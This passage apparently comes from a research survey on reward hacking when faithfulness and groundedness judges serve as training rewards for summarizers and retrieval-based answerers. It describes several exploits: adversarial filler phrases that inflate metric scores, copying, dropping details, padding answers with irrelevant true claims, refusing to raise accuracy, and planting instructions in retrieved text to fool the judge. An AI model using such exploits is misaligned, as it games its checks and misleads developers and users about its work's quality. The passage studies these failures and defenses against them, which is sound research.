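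On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, the phrases alone scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. This increase was often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller models. The table shows examples that Ramprasad and Wallace picked for illustration, so the effects in it are larger than average.

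| Metric | Claim in the summary | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary plus phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | Byte pair encoding helps confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4's UK release date | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | Water has "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

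For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is almost exactly the average of the other two scores. Taking the minimum instead would have left the water claim at 0.005. For SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, the combined score is well above the average, which is about 0.63 for both, so averaging doesn't fully explain the result. Taking the minimum can't help if the policy writes only the phrase.

Ramprasad and Wallace argue that these strings are a fair test because researchers present factuality metrics as suitable for any document and summary. The strings may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the summaries the metrics were built to score, but that objection is even weaker when a metric serves as a reward, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well, however strange.

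These results count against premise 3, that the judge uses the material. Four metrics were given the article and still gave high scores to a phrase that contained no information about it. Ramprasad and Wallace found the phrases by searching and didn't train a policy, so it is unclear how soon a policy would find them during training.

The phrases barely affected GPT-4o-mini's judgments. This is encouraging, but the search for phrases pooled results from all the metrics rather than targeting GPT-4o-mini. A policy trained against a prompted judge might find something more effective, like the made-up platform rules that fooled gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4o-mini also sometimes relied on its own knowledge when the source contradicted it.

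### Faithful summaries that say little

Even a perfect faithfulness judge would leave some exploits open. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a factuality metric on a scale from 0 to 1 should score a document about 1 when it is used as its own summary, and an empty summary about 0. A full copy therefore gets a top score by design. The score for an empty summary has to be set by convention, because an empty summary makes no claims that could be unsupported.

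Suppose an article has ten facts that a reader needs. The table gives support and coverage scores for three summaries. Support measures faithfulness as the share of a summary's claims that the article backs up, and coverage is the share of the ten facts that the summary includes.

| Summary | Support | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true sentence with one of the facts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
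| Eight claims, of which seven are supported and state needed facts | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| The whole article, copied | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A judge that measures only support scores a single supported sentence above a far more useful summary with one mistake. It also gives no credit for precision, so "People died in an eruption" is a safer claim than one that gives a specific number of deaths. The judge can give these scores without making an error, so they count against premise 4, that an output that passes the check does the task.

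Copying makes improvements in faithfulness hard to interpret. *FEQA* (2020) notes that systems that copy sentences are largely faithful because they copy, and that errors become more common as summaries depart from the source's wording. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured the effect by training the same model on four groups of news headlines, sorted by how many of their words came from the article. The model trained on the least copied headlines took 50% of its words from the article, and human raters judged its output faithful 72% of the time. For the model trained on the most copied headlines, the figures were 87% and 89%. Neither model was trained specifically for faithfulness.

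The four models provide a baseline for how much copying alone improves faithfulness. Ladhak and colleagues compared two published methods for improving faithfulness with this baseline. Both methods were more faithful than the ordinary model, but they also copied more, and neither consistently beat a baseline model that copied equally often. Ladhak and colleagues then trained a selector to choose the least copied summary that still looked faithful. On the headlines, the selector reduced the share of words taken from the article from 76% to 65%, while the faithfulness rating rose from 83% to 84%. Faithfulness can therefore improve without more copying, though copying is the easier way to improve it.

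### Training on a faithfulness reward

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used an entailment model as the reward for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The reward was the log-probability that the article implied the summary, combined with a KL penalty. The policy and the judge each had 11 billion parameters. The table compares the starting policy with the version trained with the weaker KL penalty.

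| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that the judge accepts | 63.9% | 94.7% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 |
| Words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% |
| Faithful, according to human raters | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| Covers the important content, according to human raters | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to human raters | 35.0% | 61.0% |

The summaries became shorter and their vocabulary moved closer to the article's, but copied passages were still very short, and people rated the summaries much higher. A stronger KL penalty kept the length almost unchanged and produced smaller improvements on all three human ratings. The judge's acceptance rate was above the human rating by 37 points before training and 38 points afterward, so by that measure there was almost no reward hacking.

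However, training had mostly removed the errors that the judge could detect, so the remaining ones were harder for it to catch. Even if the judge accepted every summary that the raters accepted, it must have accepted at least about half of the unfaithful ones before training and 88% afterward. These figures are rough because the human ratings cover only 100 articles, but the error analysis is consistent with them. Most of the remaining errors were small additions such as names, numbers and job titles, and the judge had accepted most of them. For example, one summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article.

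Roit and colleagues also examined 60 cases in which the judge's verdict changed during training, usually from rejecting a summary to accepting it. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one. For example, in a summary about two astronauts, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth". The smallest policy, with 220 million parameters, went much further and produced summaries half as long as the human-written ones.

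The judge also affects whether summaries get longer or shorter. On Reddit posts, a policy trained on an entailment reward wrote summaries of about 27 tokens, close to the 28 of its starting policy. An earlier policy that other researchers trained on human preferences averaged 37.

Dropping details did little harm to the BBC summaries, perhaps because so many of the details were made up. Human raters found only 24% of the dataset's reference summaries faithful, and the starting policy was trained on summaries like these. A policy that starts out mostly faithful has less to gain from fixing errors.

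Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied such a policy. Their task was to write long answers to questions from retrieved passages, so the results apply only indirectly to summaries, but the reward was the same kind of score. It was the share of sentences that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck accepted as supported. They explain the incentive to copy with a formula:

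reward = s_w + ρ(s_c − s_w)

Here s_w is the share of self-written sentences that the passages support, s_c is the share for copied sentences, and ρ is the proportion of sentences that the policy copies. In human labels on one dataset, s_w was 87.8% and s_c was 98.1%. A policy that copied nothing could therefore raise its reward from 87.8% to 98.1% by copying everything, without getting any better at writing supported sentences.

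Qwen3.5-9B was trained on this reward with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A vacuous sentence is one the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures how often the answers contain the known correct short answers.

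| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the support reward alone, the policy copied most of its text and nearly stopped writing. The KL penalty prevented the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled and more sentences were vacuous. With the copy penalty, the policy declined most questions. In all three cases the reward rose while exact match fell, which is reward hacking even under the narrower definition. The KL penalty only reduced the damage.

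GRPO makes the problem worse because it gives every sentence in an answer the same credit. In samples from the starting models, it would have reinforced 72% of the copied sentences it affected, compared with 75.5% of the self-written sentences that made a real, supported claim.

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trains summarizers on preferences derived from several metrics. The paper says that using one metric directly as a reward can make training unstable, and that combining several usually means choosing their weights by hand. Its method should help when the metrics make different mistakes, but it would help less against the phrase "the document discusses", which raised the scores of four metrics at once.

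### Rewarding original writing and coverage

Pham and colleagues' method gives a sentence credit only if it isn't copied or vacuous and the passages support it. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words are in verbatim matches of five words or more. The method then compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence can't benefit from being in a good answer.

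The tests covered four models and five sets of questions. The median error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported self-written sentences per answer rose by 46%. Copying, vacuous sentences and refusals all became less common. Human annotators found 24.8% of one trained model's sentences unsupported, down from 33.2% before training. In 75 comparisons of whole answers, they preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the starting model's 12 times, with the rest tied.

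The copy test only compares words, so it counts a close paraphrase as original writing. The trained models produced fewer near-copies than the starting models in 17 of 20 settings, so they weren't exploiting this much. A more practical problem is that refusals get no reward, so the policy answers more questions that it would be better to refuse because the passages don't contain the answer.

Coverage terms address omission more directly. Omissions are common in medical notes. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 machine-written sentences that found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. Omissions are also harder for a doctor to fix than false statements, which are visible on the page, because the doctor has to remember the missing information from the visit. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation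 with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) uses an F1 score, the harmonic mean of support and coverage, as the reward, and its training prompt tells the model to maximize that score.

Adding coverage can make the judge less accurate about faithfulness. QuestEval's faithfulness part alone correlated with human ratings of consistency at 0.465, and the combined score at 0.42, but the correlation with ratings of relevance rose from 0.22 to 0.39. QuestEval's coverage part also checks only that the summary contains an answer to each question, even a wrong one, so the faithfulness part has to detect the mistake.

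Someone also has to decide which facts matter. Scialom and colleagues point out that a buyer and a seller may want different information from the same contract. QuestEval learns its weights from what human-written news summaries tend to include, so they may not suit other readers.

Rewarding coverage also encourages long summaries, since a copy of the whole article scores perfectly on both support and coverage. *SUMONE* (2026) describes a summarizer that condenses an AI agent's history. Its reward depends on how accurately and completely hidden parts of the history can be reconstructed from the summary. Because this could favor overly long summaries, the researchers subtract a penalty proportional to length. A penalty that is too small still lets the summarizer copy freely, while one that is too large encourages it to leave things out again.

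*MaxIM* (2026) trains a summarizer that updates its summary at every step. The summarizer can't recover information it discards early, so the reward gives more weight to sufficiency (whether the summary retains what later steps need) than to consistency with the source. Both terms fade out partway through training, and after that the policy learns only from success on the task. This gives it less time to exploit errors in the two scores.

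Coverage is especially risky when the list of required facts comes from something other than the source. The study of clinical notes compared machine-written notes with notes by physical therapists, who had also written down things they saw, such as how a patient walked. Nobody had said these things aloud, so they weren't in the transcript the model worked from. The researchers therefore report coverage separately for facts the transcript supports and facts it doesn't. A reward that combined them would penalize the model for missing facts it had no access to, and the model could earn that credit only by guessing.

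## Whether the judge uses the source it is shown

A judge can receive an article and still base its score mostly on the summary. Four faithfulness metrics did this when they gave high scores to the phrase "the document discusses". To test premise 3, that the judge uses the material, researchers can keep the output fixed and change the source. If the score hardly changes, it didn't depend much on the source.

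### Two parts of a score

Let r(x, y) be the score of output y when the judge has source x, and let r̄(y) be the average score of the same output with other sources x′. The score is then the sum of two parts:

r(x, y) = r̄(y) + (r(x, y) − r̄(y))

The first part is the score the output would get regardless of the source, and the remainder is due to this particular source. The table splits the scores of five outputs for the volcano article this way, using illustrative numbers. The other two sources are a football article and a rental contract.

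| Output | Volcano article | Football article | Rental contract | r̄(y) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Summary with an invented death toll | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| "The document discusses" | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| Invented death toll plus the phrase | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Opening sentence of the volcano article | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

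Adding the phrase to the faulty summary raises its score from 0.40 to 0.67. The source-independent part of the score rises by 0.45 and the rest falls by 0.18, so the summary gains only from text that would score well with any source. A policy can get this bonus on every article it trains on.

If a judge completely ignores its source x, the remainder is zero for every output and the score is just r(q, y). Every exploit that works without the source therefore still works. Some image judges have this problem because they rely on text alone.

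A judge needs to be sensitive to the source, but even a large remainder doesn't make it safe. The copied sentence has the largest remainder in the table because it scores well only with the right article. Rewarding the remainder alone would make the phrase worthless, but it would also widen the copied sentence's lead over the accurate summary from 0.08 to 0.12.

The result also depends on which sources the tester swaps in. A judge that only checks whether the summary and the article share a topic would react strongly if a rental contract replaced the article, but would still miss a wrong death toll. Swapping in the same article with one figure changed is a much harder test.

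### Why a plain average can mislead

Averaging works if the judge's scores mean the same thing for every source. Reward models trained on comparisons learn only which of two responses to the same prompt is better, so their scores for different prompts may be on different scales. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. One response scores 1,000,000 on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest. Another scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the rest. The first averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second is better on 99.9% of prompts.

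Mao and colleagues therefore average preferences instead of scores. If Δr(x) is the gap between two responses' scores under prompt x, the source-independent part of the gap is the constant d for which

average over x of σ(Δr(x) − d) = 1/2

The logistic function σ turns a gap into the probability of preferring the first response. In the example, d is about −1, which correctly favors the second response.

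*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a reward model identical responses and changed only a demographic attribute in the prompt. The scores were higher under the white and male prompts. A score difference that depends only on the prompt has no effect on GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. But the reward model also used the attribute to judge between responses, favoring those tailored to it, so GRPO would teach the policy to answer the groups differently.

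### Removing the question and replacing it

Most swap tests on reward models change the user's prompt rather than a separate document. Mao and colleagues tested the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B on two of its training datasets, replacing each prompt with random prompts from the same data. The score gaps between preferred and rejected responses stayed centered on their original values.

This can happen because of how the model is trained. It has to score the preferred response above the rejected one, and each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt. The model can therefore succeed by learning which response looks better, without relating either to the prompt.

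Mao and colleagues then built a dataset in which that shortcut should fail. They duplicated half of the examples in a public preference dataset, reversed the preferences in the copies, and gave the copied prompts an added instruction that justified the reversal, such as a request for the shortest possible response. A small reward model trained on the mixture mostly learned to prefer the responses that people had originally rejected. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained only on the original examples.

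Math problems allow a similar test. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct. The researchers removed the question, removed half of the solution, or paired the solution with a different question. The table shows average accuracy on four math benchmarks when the reward model picked the best of several solutions.

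| What the judge received | Skywork judge, best of 16 | Llama judge, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No judge, one solution per question | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Full solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Full solution with a different question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

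The Skywork judge dropped only 0.4 points without the question, less than without either half of the solution. The scores themselves also generally changed less without the question than without some of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem.

The results with a different question complicate this conclusion. The Llama judge lost its entire advantage over having no judge, so it can't have ignored the question. Changing the numbers in the question also altered the Skywork judge's scores more than removing the question did, especially on grade-school problems. Perhaps the judges can infer most of a missing question from the solution, but detect a mismatch when the wrong question is present. If so, replacing the source is a better test of whether a judge uses it than removing the source.

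The two policies also differed in how much a judge could help them. The Skywork judge chose among solutions from a 7B model that was already right 64.4% of the time, and even with the full input it added only 2.1 points. The Llama judge added 10.4 points to a much weaker 1B model, and removing the question reduced that gain by 3 points.

### Sources that contradict what the judge knows

A judge may read the source and still score against it. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with GPT-4o-mini, the metric that had best resisted their padding and phrases. They used a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, each paired with a false variant and an article rewritten to support that variant. The judge should score the true claim higher when given the original article, but the false one higher when given the rewritten article, which supports only the false one.

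GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher than the supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original articles. With articles rewritten to contradict what the model learned in training, this rose to about 3%, and the average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported summaries shrank. The judge still favored the supported summary in most cases, but it seems to score familiar claims somewhat higher even when the article doesn't support them. That increase belongs in r̄(y) because it doesn't depend on the article.

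In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found much larger failures with reference answers. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. For each reference, one candidate matched it and one didn't. The table shows accuracy on science questions when the replacement was a random answer from the same dataset.

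| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, and one that relied only on its own correct knowledge would score close to 0%. GPT-4o's 49.8% therefore doesn't mean it ignored the reference half the time. The most common failure was rejecting a candidate that matched the replaced reference, even though recognizing the match required little more than comparing two names.

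Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the reference with the judge's own wrong answer. Accuracy hardly fell, so the judges could follow the instructions when the reference matched their beliefs. Plausible replacements caused smaller drops than random ones, and questions about fast-changing facts caused smaller drops than questions about permanent ones. The result for fast-changing facts is encouraging for judging news summaries, since a judge is unlikely to have firm beliefs about the details of recent events.

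Changing the prompt helped only partly. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, although the same request helped when the replacement was plausible. Having the judge commit to its own answer first, which worked well on math, might also backfire here by giving it another reason to trust that answer. Switching the judge to GPT-5 made the biggest difference, with a loss of at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

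### Comparing two answers to the same source

A judge that tries to use the source may still use it badly. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 2,000 pairs of responses, each with a document or other context. The judge must apply four criteria in order: whether a refusal to answer is justified, then faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. It moves to the next criterion only if the responses tie on the current one. It sees each pair twice, once in each order, and must choose correctly both times, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

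The best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3% overall. It was right on 84.4% of the faithfulness comparisons for question answering but only 59.2% of those for summaries. MiniCheck-7B, a much smaller model, reached 70.4% on the summaries.

Many judges did worse than guessing when the context didn't contain the answer and they had to pick a response that declined to answer over one that invented an answer. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 22.8% of the time, and Skywork-70B, a model trained as a judge, 11.2%. Both did far better when the context contained the answer and the refusal was wrong, which suggests that they favored a substantive response regardless of the context.

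A judge may also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-4o checked six judges' explanations to see whether each correct choice followed from the intended criterion. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when only the choices that met this test counted as correct. GPT-4o could have misread some explanations, but a judge that gets the right result for an irrelevant reason is easier to exploit than its accuracy suggests.

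### Training on swapped sources

The swap test can also supply training data. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, added two kinds of comparison to a reward model's training set. The first pairs a response to the prompt with a response to a different prompt, and labels the matching response as better. The second pairs two responses to other prompts and labels them a tie.

Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of the volcano article, and both candidates summarize football matches. One is long and full of bold text, while the other is short and plain. A reward model that rewards length and formatting will score the first higher, but the training data labels the pair a tie, so the model learns not to reward either feature on its own. Developers don't have to list such features in advance, which matters because a policy may find ones they haven't thought of.

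This raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. When Liu and colleagues trained policies with the two reward models, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses with a baseline model's and adjusts for length, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as its judge, so it is not a hidden check of correctness. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparisons with responses to other prompts are effective.

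At each step, Mao and colleagues' method trains the reward model on existing pairs with a small source-independent gap and postpones pairs where the preferred response already wins regardless of the prompt. With an 8B Llama model, RewardBench accuracy rose from 72% to 82%, compared with 77% for Liu and colleagues' method. When the reward model picked the best of 32 responses, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.8% to 44.7%. Mao and colleagues don't use the source-dependent part directly as a reward because a simple sum of the two parts may not describe every reward model accurately. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) has a similar aim. It trains the reward model to favor responses for matching the intention behind the prompt rather than for features unrelated to it.

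Responses to other prompts are usually easy to recognize by topic, so training on them should teach a judge to check whether a summary is about the volcano, but it may not teach the judge to check the death toll. Teaching that would take sources that differ only in the relevant detail. MiniCheck's training data came close to this, yet MiniCheck was still fooled by "the document discusses". Training a judge to notice missing evidence for ordinary claims evidently doesn't teach it how to handle text that makes no claim.

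### Quoting evidence and checking single claims

Another approach is to make the judge quote its evidence. One prompt in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of long answers based on documents, has the judge label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of evidence. The judge must also copy a relevant excerpt from the document for every sentence, except those that need no evidence. A simple program could then confirm that each excerpt appears in the document.

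A judge can quote a real excerpt that doesn't support the claim. For the eleven deaths in the volcano summary, a careless judge could quote the sentence about the 2014 toll and mark the claim as supported. The label for sentences that need no evidence may be another loophole, because a policy could add empty sentences if they counted in its favor. The benchmark's successor, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), compares combinations of judge models and prompts on 320 labeled examples. This comparison helps in choosing a good judge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of requiring quotations.

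There is more direct evidence on checking claims one at a time. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four ways of asking a judge whether a reference fully supports, partially supports or doesn't support an answer. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on two datasets. In one, the bad answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference. In the other, the bad answers contained only half of the required answers.

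| What the judge checks | Misconceptions | Half-answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim in the answer | 97.8% | 56.5% |
| The answer as a whole, using a rubric | 96.8% | 72.0% |
| Each claim in the reference | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Each claim in both | 98.0% | 80.3% |

Checking the answer's claims worked well for contradictions but poorly for omissions, because a missing fact is not on the list of claims to check. With this method, GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the half-answers as incomplete. It recognized 87% when it listed the reference's claims instead. Checking both used more tokens and was less accurate on the half-answers than checking the reference's claims alone.

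The best method depends on how complete an answer has to be. When Zhang relabeled 60 examples by hand with a looser standard, checking the answer's claims did slightly better than the rubric. When a language model wrote the answers, the judge that checked the reference's claims marked most of the supposedly complete answers as incomplete, although nobody had verified that they were complete.

Zhang's test also can't show whether any of these methods resists copying, because every fully supported answer in it was an exact copy of the reference.

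## Answers checked against retrieved documents

Many search assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds documents related to the user's question and a language model writes an answer from them. A judge can check the answer against these documents much as it would check a summary against an article. Researchers usually call faithfulness to the retrieved documents "groundedness". Unlike a summary, the answer has to address a question. The system's designers, a search engine or the policy itself also has to choose the documents.

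### From an answer to a score

A typical groundedness check splits the answer into claims, looks for evidence for each claim, labels the claim as supported or unsupported, and combines the labels into a score. The labels can come from the same kinds of entailment models, trained checkers and prompted models that judge summaries.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes three metrics that differ mainly in which claims they keep. FActScore extracts atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information, but its extraction method only suits biographies. SAFE covers other subjects, rewrites claims that contain vague references, and drops claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm and uses the neighboring sentences to interpret them. It has no relevance check, because its designers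 argued that SAFE's check also removes many verifiable claims.

If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, the two basic measures are:

precision = S/T

recall = min(1, S/K)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are supported, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. K is a target number of supported claims, often the median number of claims across the models in the comparison. If K is 20, an answer with 25 claims, 10 of them supported, has a precision of 0.40, a recall of 0.50 and an F1@K of 0.44. This recall is a weak proxy for coverage because any 20 supported claims give a recall of 1, whether or not they include what the user needed.

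### Who chooses the evidence

Some tasks come with a fixed set of passages, and the judge checks the answer against those. The policy can copy from the passages but can't replace them, so premise 5 (that the policy cannot alter, choose or imitate the material) mostly holds.

Other judges run a web search for each claim. The search query comes from the claim, so the policy influences what the judge reads by choosing what to claim. Research agents have even more control, since they run their own searches and cite the pages the judge checks. The judge can confirm that a cited page supports a claim, but the page may be wrong, and one such page is enough for a false claim to pass. Retrieved text can also contain instructions aimed at the judge, such as an order to mark every claim as supported.

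The choice of evidence affects the scores even when no policy is exploiting it. Amatya and colleagues checked the same machine-written biographies first against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision for an untrained model fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. The articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web results supported, and a true claim without retrieved evidence gets the same label as a false one. Two trained models ranked below the untrained model when checked against web results but above it when checked against Wikipedia.

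*The FACTS Leaderboard* avoids this problem in its test of models that search the web. Its judge compares each model's answer with a known correct answer instead of with the pages the model found, and every model uses the same search engine.

### Five training methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for making language models more factual. They first rebuilt each method in its original setup but could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. They then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the results on two sets of short questions and two sets of prompts that call for long answers. For the long answers, the judge checked claims against web search results. The models answered from memory, so they could not copy from those results, but they could still choose what to write about.

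Three of the methods score claims against retrieved evidence during training. FLAME ranks answers by S/T and trains the policy to prefer the higher-ranked ones. FactAlign labels an answer desirable if its SAFE score is above the model's own average, and also labels individual sentences. FactGRPO uses a reward based on S/(1 + T).

The other two methods rely mainly on short correct answers. KnowRL rewards the model for answering correctly and for declining to answer. It also has a reward term based on Wikipedia evidence, but that term gave no signal on open-ended prompts. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, puts that estimate in the prompt, and rewards the model for answering or refusing accordingly.

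The table shows results on 490 biographies. The last two columns exclude supported claims that don't help answer the prompt.

| Method | Main basis of the reward | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision after filtering | F1@20 after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| FLAME | Retrieved evidence | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| FactAlign | Retrieved evidence | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6% |
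| FactGRPO | Retrieved evidence | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| KnowRL | Short correct answers | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% |
| FAITH | Short correct answers | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6% |

No method significantly beat the untrained model overall on any of the four datasets. Only two individual measures improved significantly, both on biographies after filtering. FAITH's precision rose, but only because its answers contained almost no information. FactGRPO's F1@K rose by 1.7 points, but the gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23. On TruthfulQA, one of the short-question sets, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH.

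The researchers trained each method only once, updated a small add-on to the model rather than all its parameters, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training, so their results don't rule out that evidence-based rewards can work. The original FactGRPO paper reported that precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%.

In its original setup, the released FactAlign model beat the model it was built from. The number of claims per answer hardly changed, but unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 and supported ones rose from 30.5 to 32.4. The improvement also appeared when the researchers replaced web search with a Wikipedia index. However, they measured it with SAFE, which was also the basis of FactAlign's reward, so it was not an independent hidden check.

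### True claims that don't answer the question

FactGRPO's reward is S/(1 + T) plus a bonus of up to 0.1 when another judge prefers the answer to a reference response. Badly formatted outputs get −1. The formula allows another bonus for detail, but the released settings turn it off.

Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero when an answer makes no claims. It also discourages very short answers. Under S/T, an answer with one safe, supported claim scores 1.00. Under S/(1 + T), it scores 0.50, and an answer with ten supported claims out of ten scores 0.91.

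However, the formula makes padding profitable. Suppose a biography makes ten claims and the evidence supports eight:

8/(1 + 10) = 0.73

The policy then adds 20 true claims about something else, and the judge correctly labels them all as supported:

28/(1 + 30) = 0.90

Even if only the shorter biography gets the full relevance bonus, it scores just 0.83. The padded version still scores higher, even though both of its unsupported claims remain.

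Under the formula, an extra claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the current score. At 0.73, a useful detail with a 60% chance of support lowers the expected score to 0.72, while a general statement with a 95% chance raises it to 0.75. The policy can therefore raise its expected score by replacing specific facts about an obscure person with safe facts about that person's profession.

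One FactGRPO model did something similar when asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It said it had no information about Suarez, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type, and named some famous designers. The factual part of the reward was 0.93. If the model had only said it didn't know, it would have made no claims and scored zero. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

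In Amatya and colleagues' tests, 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. They call this reward hacking, and the reward does rise with the number of such claims. But the rate for methods that gave long answers ranged from 36% to 46%, so there is no sign that training on this reward made padding more common. In a first run without the relevance bonus, the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so the policy had hardly begun to optimize it. The experiment shows a flaw in the reward that a policy might exploit with longer training.

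For all methods with long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general prompts. These figures probably overstate the problem. Two of the researchers checked a sample of claims by hand, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

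VeriScore was mostly right when it accepted a claim. In the same hand-checked sample, the researchers confirmed 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. The padding exploit can work even if the judge labels every claim correctly, so it counts against premise 4, that an output passing the check does the task.

A model can also gain by repeating claims, even when the judge labels each one correctly. VeriScore extracted "community leader" from one biography twice, as separate claims with slightly different wording, and counted both as supported. In another, it counted bare song titles as supported claims.

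### Refusals and one-word answers

The two methods based on short correct answers failed in different ways. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the policy has a probability p of being right, attempting an answer earns on average:

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This is less than 1 whenever p is below two thirds, so the policy should decline unless it is fairly confident. In four of Amatya and colleagues' five training runs, refusals reached 97% to 100%. The fifth run used both the initial supervised training and the lower learning rate described in the original paper, and refusals stayed near 0.2%. The reward favored refusing, but the training settings determined whether the policy learned to refuse.

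The released KnowRL model shows how refusals can distort a score. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The accuracy measure leaves out refusals, which rose from 10.2% to 93.0% of questions.

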